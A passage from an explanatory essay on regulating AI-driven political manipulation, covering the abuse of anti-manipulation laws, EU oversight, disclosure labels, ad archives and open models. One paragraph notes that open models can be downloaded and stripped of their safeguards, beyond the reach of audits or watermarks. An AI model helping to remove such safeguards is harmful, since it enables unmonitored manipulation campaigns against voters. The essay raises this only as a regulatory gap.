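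Laws against manipulation can be abused where the government itself spreads propaganda, since any official who can punish manipulation can call the opposition's claims manipulative. The Hawaii judge warned that officials may enforce vague standards according to their own biases. In 2023, Hungary's ruling party, Fidesz, created a Sovereignty Protection Office to investigate foreign influence. That purpose would have sounded reasonable to many people who worry about Russian propaganda, but the office went on to investigate an independent news site and an anti-corruption group.

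Defenders of regulation can answer that a law need not let anyone decide what is true. An authority can establish who paid for an advertisement, whether a thousand accounts have one operator, or whether a recording is genuine with much less political judgement, and courts can review its decisions. The EU also makes the Commission, not national governments, mainly responsible for overseeing the largest platforms, so a ruling party can't use those powers directly against its rivals. This protection is incomplete, since the Commission is also a political body and national authorities still enforce many of the rules. The AI Act's ban on manipulation is more open to abuse than a rule on sponsorship, because someone must decide when persuasion impairs people's ability to make an informed decision.

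### Disclosure and open models

Disclosure laws assume that information about a message will change how people respond to it. A label's effect depends on what it says. Labels on AI-written arguments did not change people's responses, but a warning about a chatbot's possible aims did reduce persuasion. Many voters will never read an archive of advertisements, but researchers can use one to find violations and reconstruct what people saw. The researchers in Cyprus found thousands of prohibited advertisements because Meta and TikTok kept public records. After Google removed the evidence, Liberties found it nearly impossible to reconstruct what people had seen on YouTube.

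Anyone can download an open model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. Even a model small enough for a laptop can be persuasive. Company policies, watermarks and audits of popular chatbots cannot constrain an operator who runs a model this way.

Anyone running a mass manipulation campaign usually has to reach people through someone else's advertising system, social network or telephone line. Rules that make those services check who is buying advertisements or running large groups of accounts apply whichever language model wrote the messages. They would not stop manipulation through an app that people use willingly, or by a government that controls both the model and the network.
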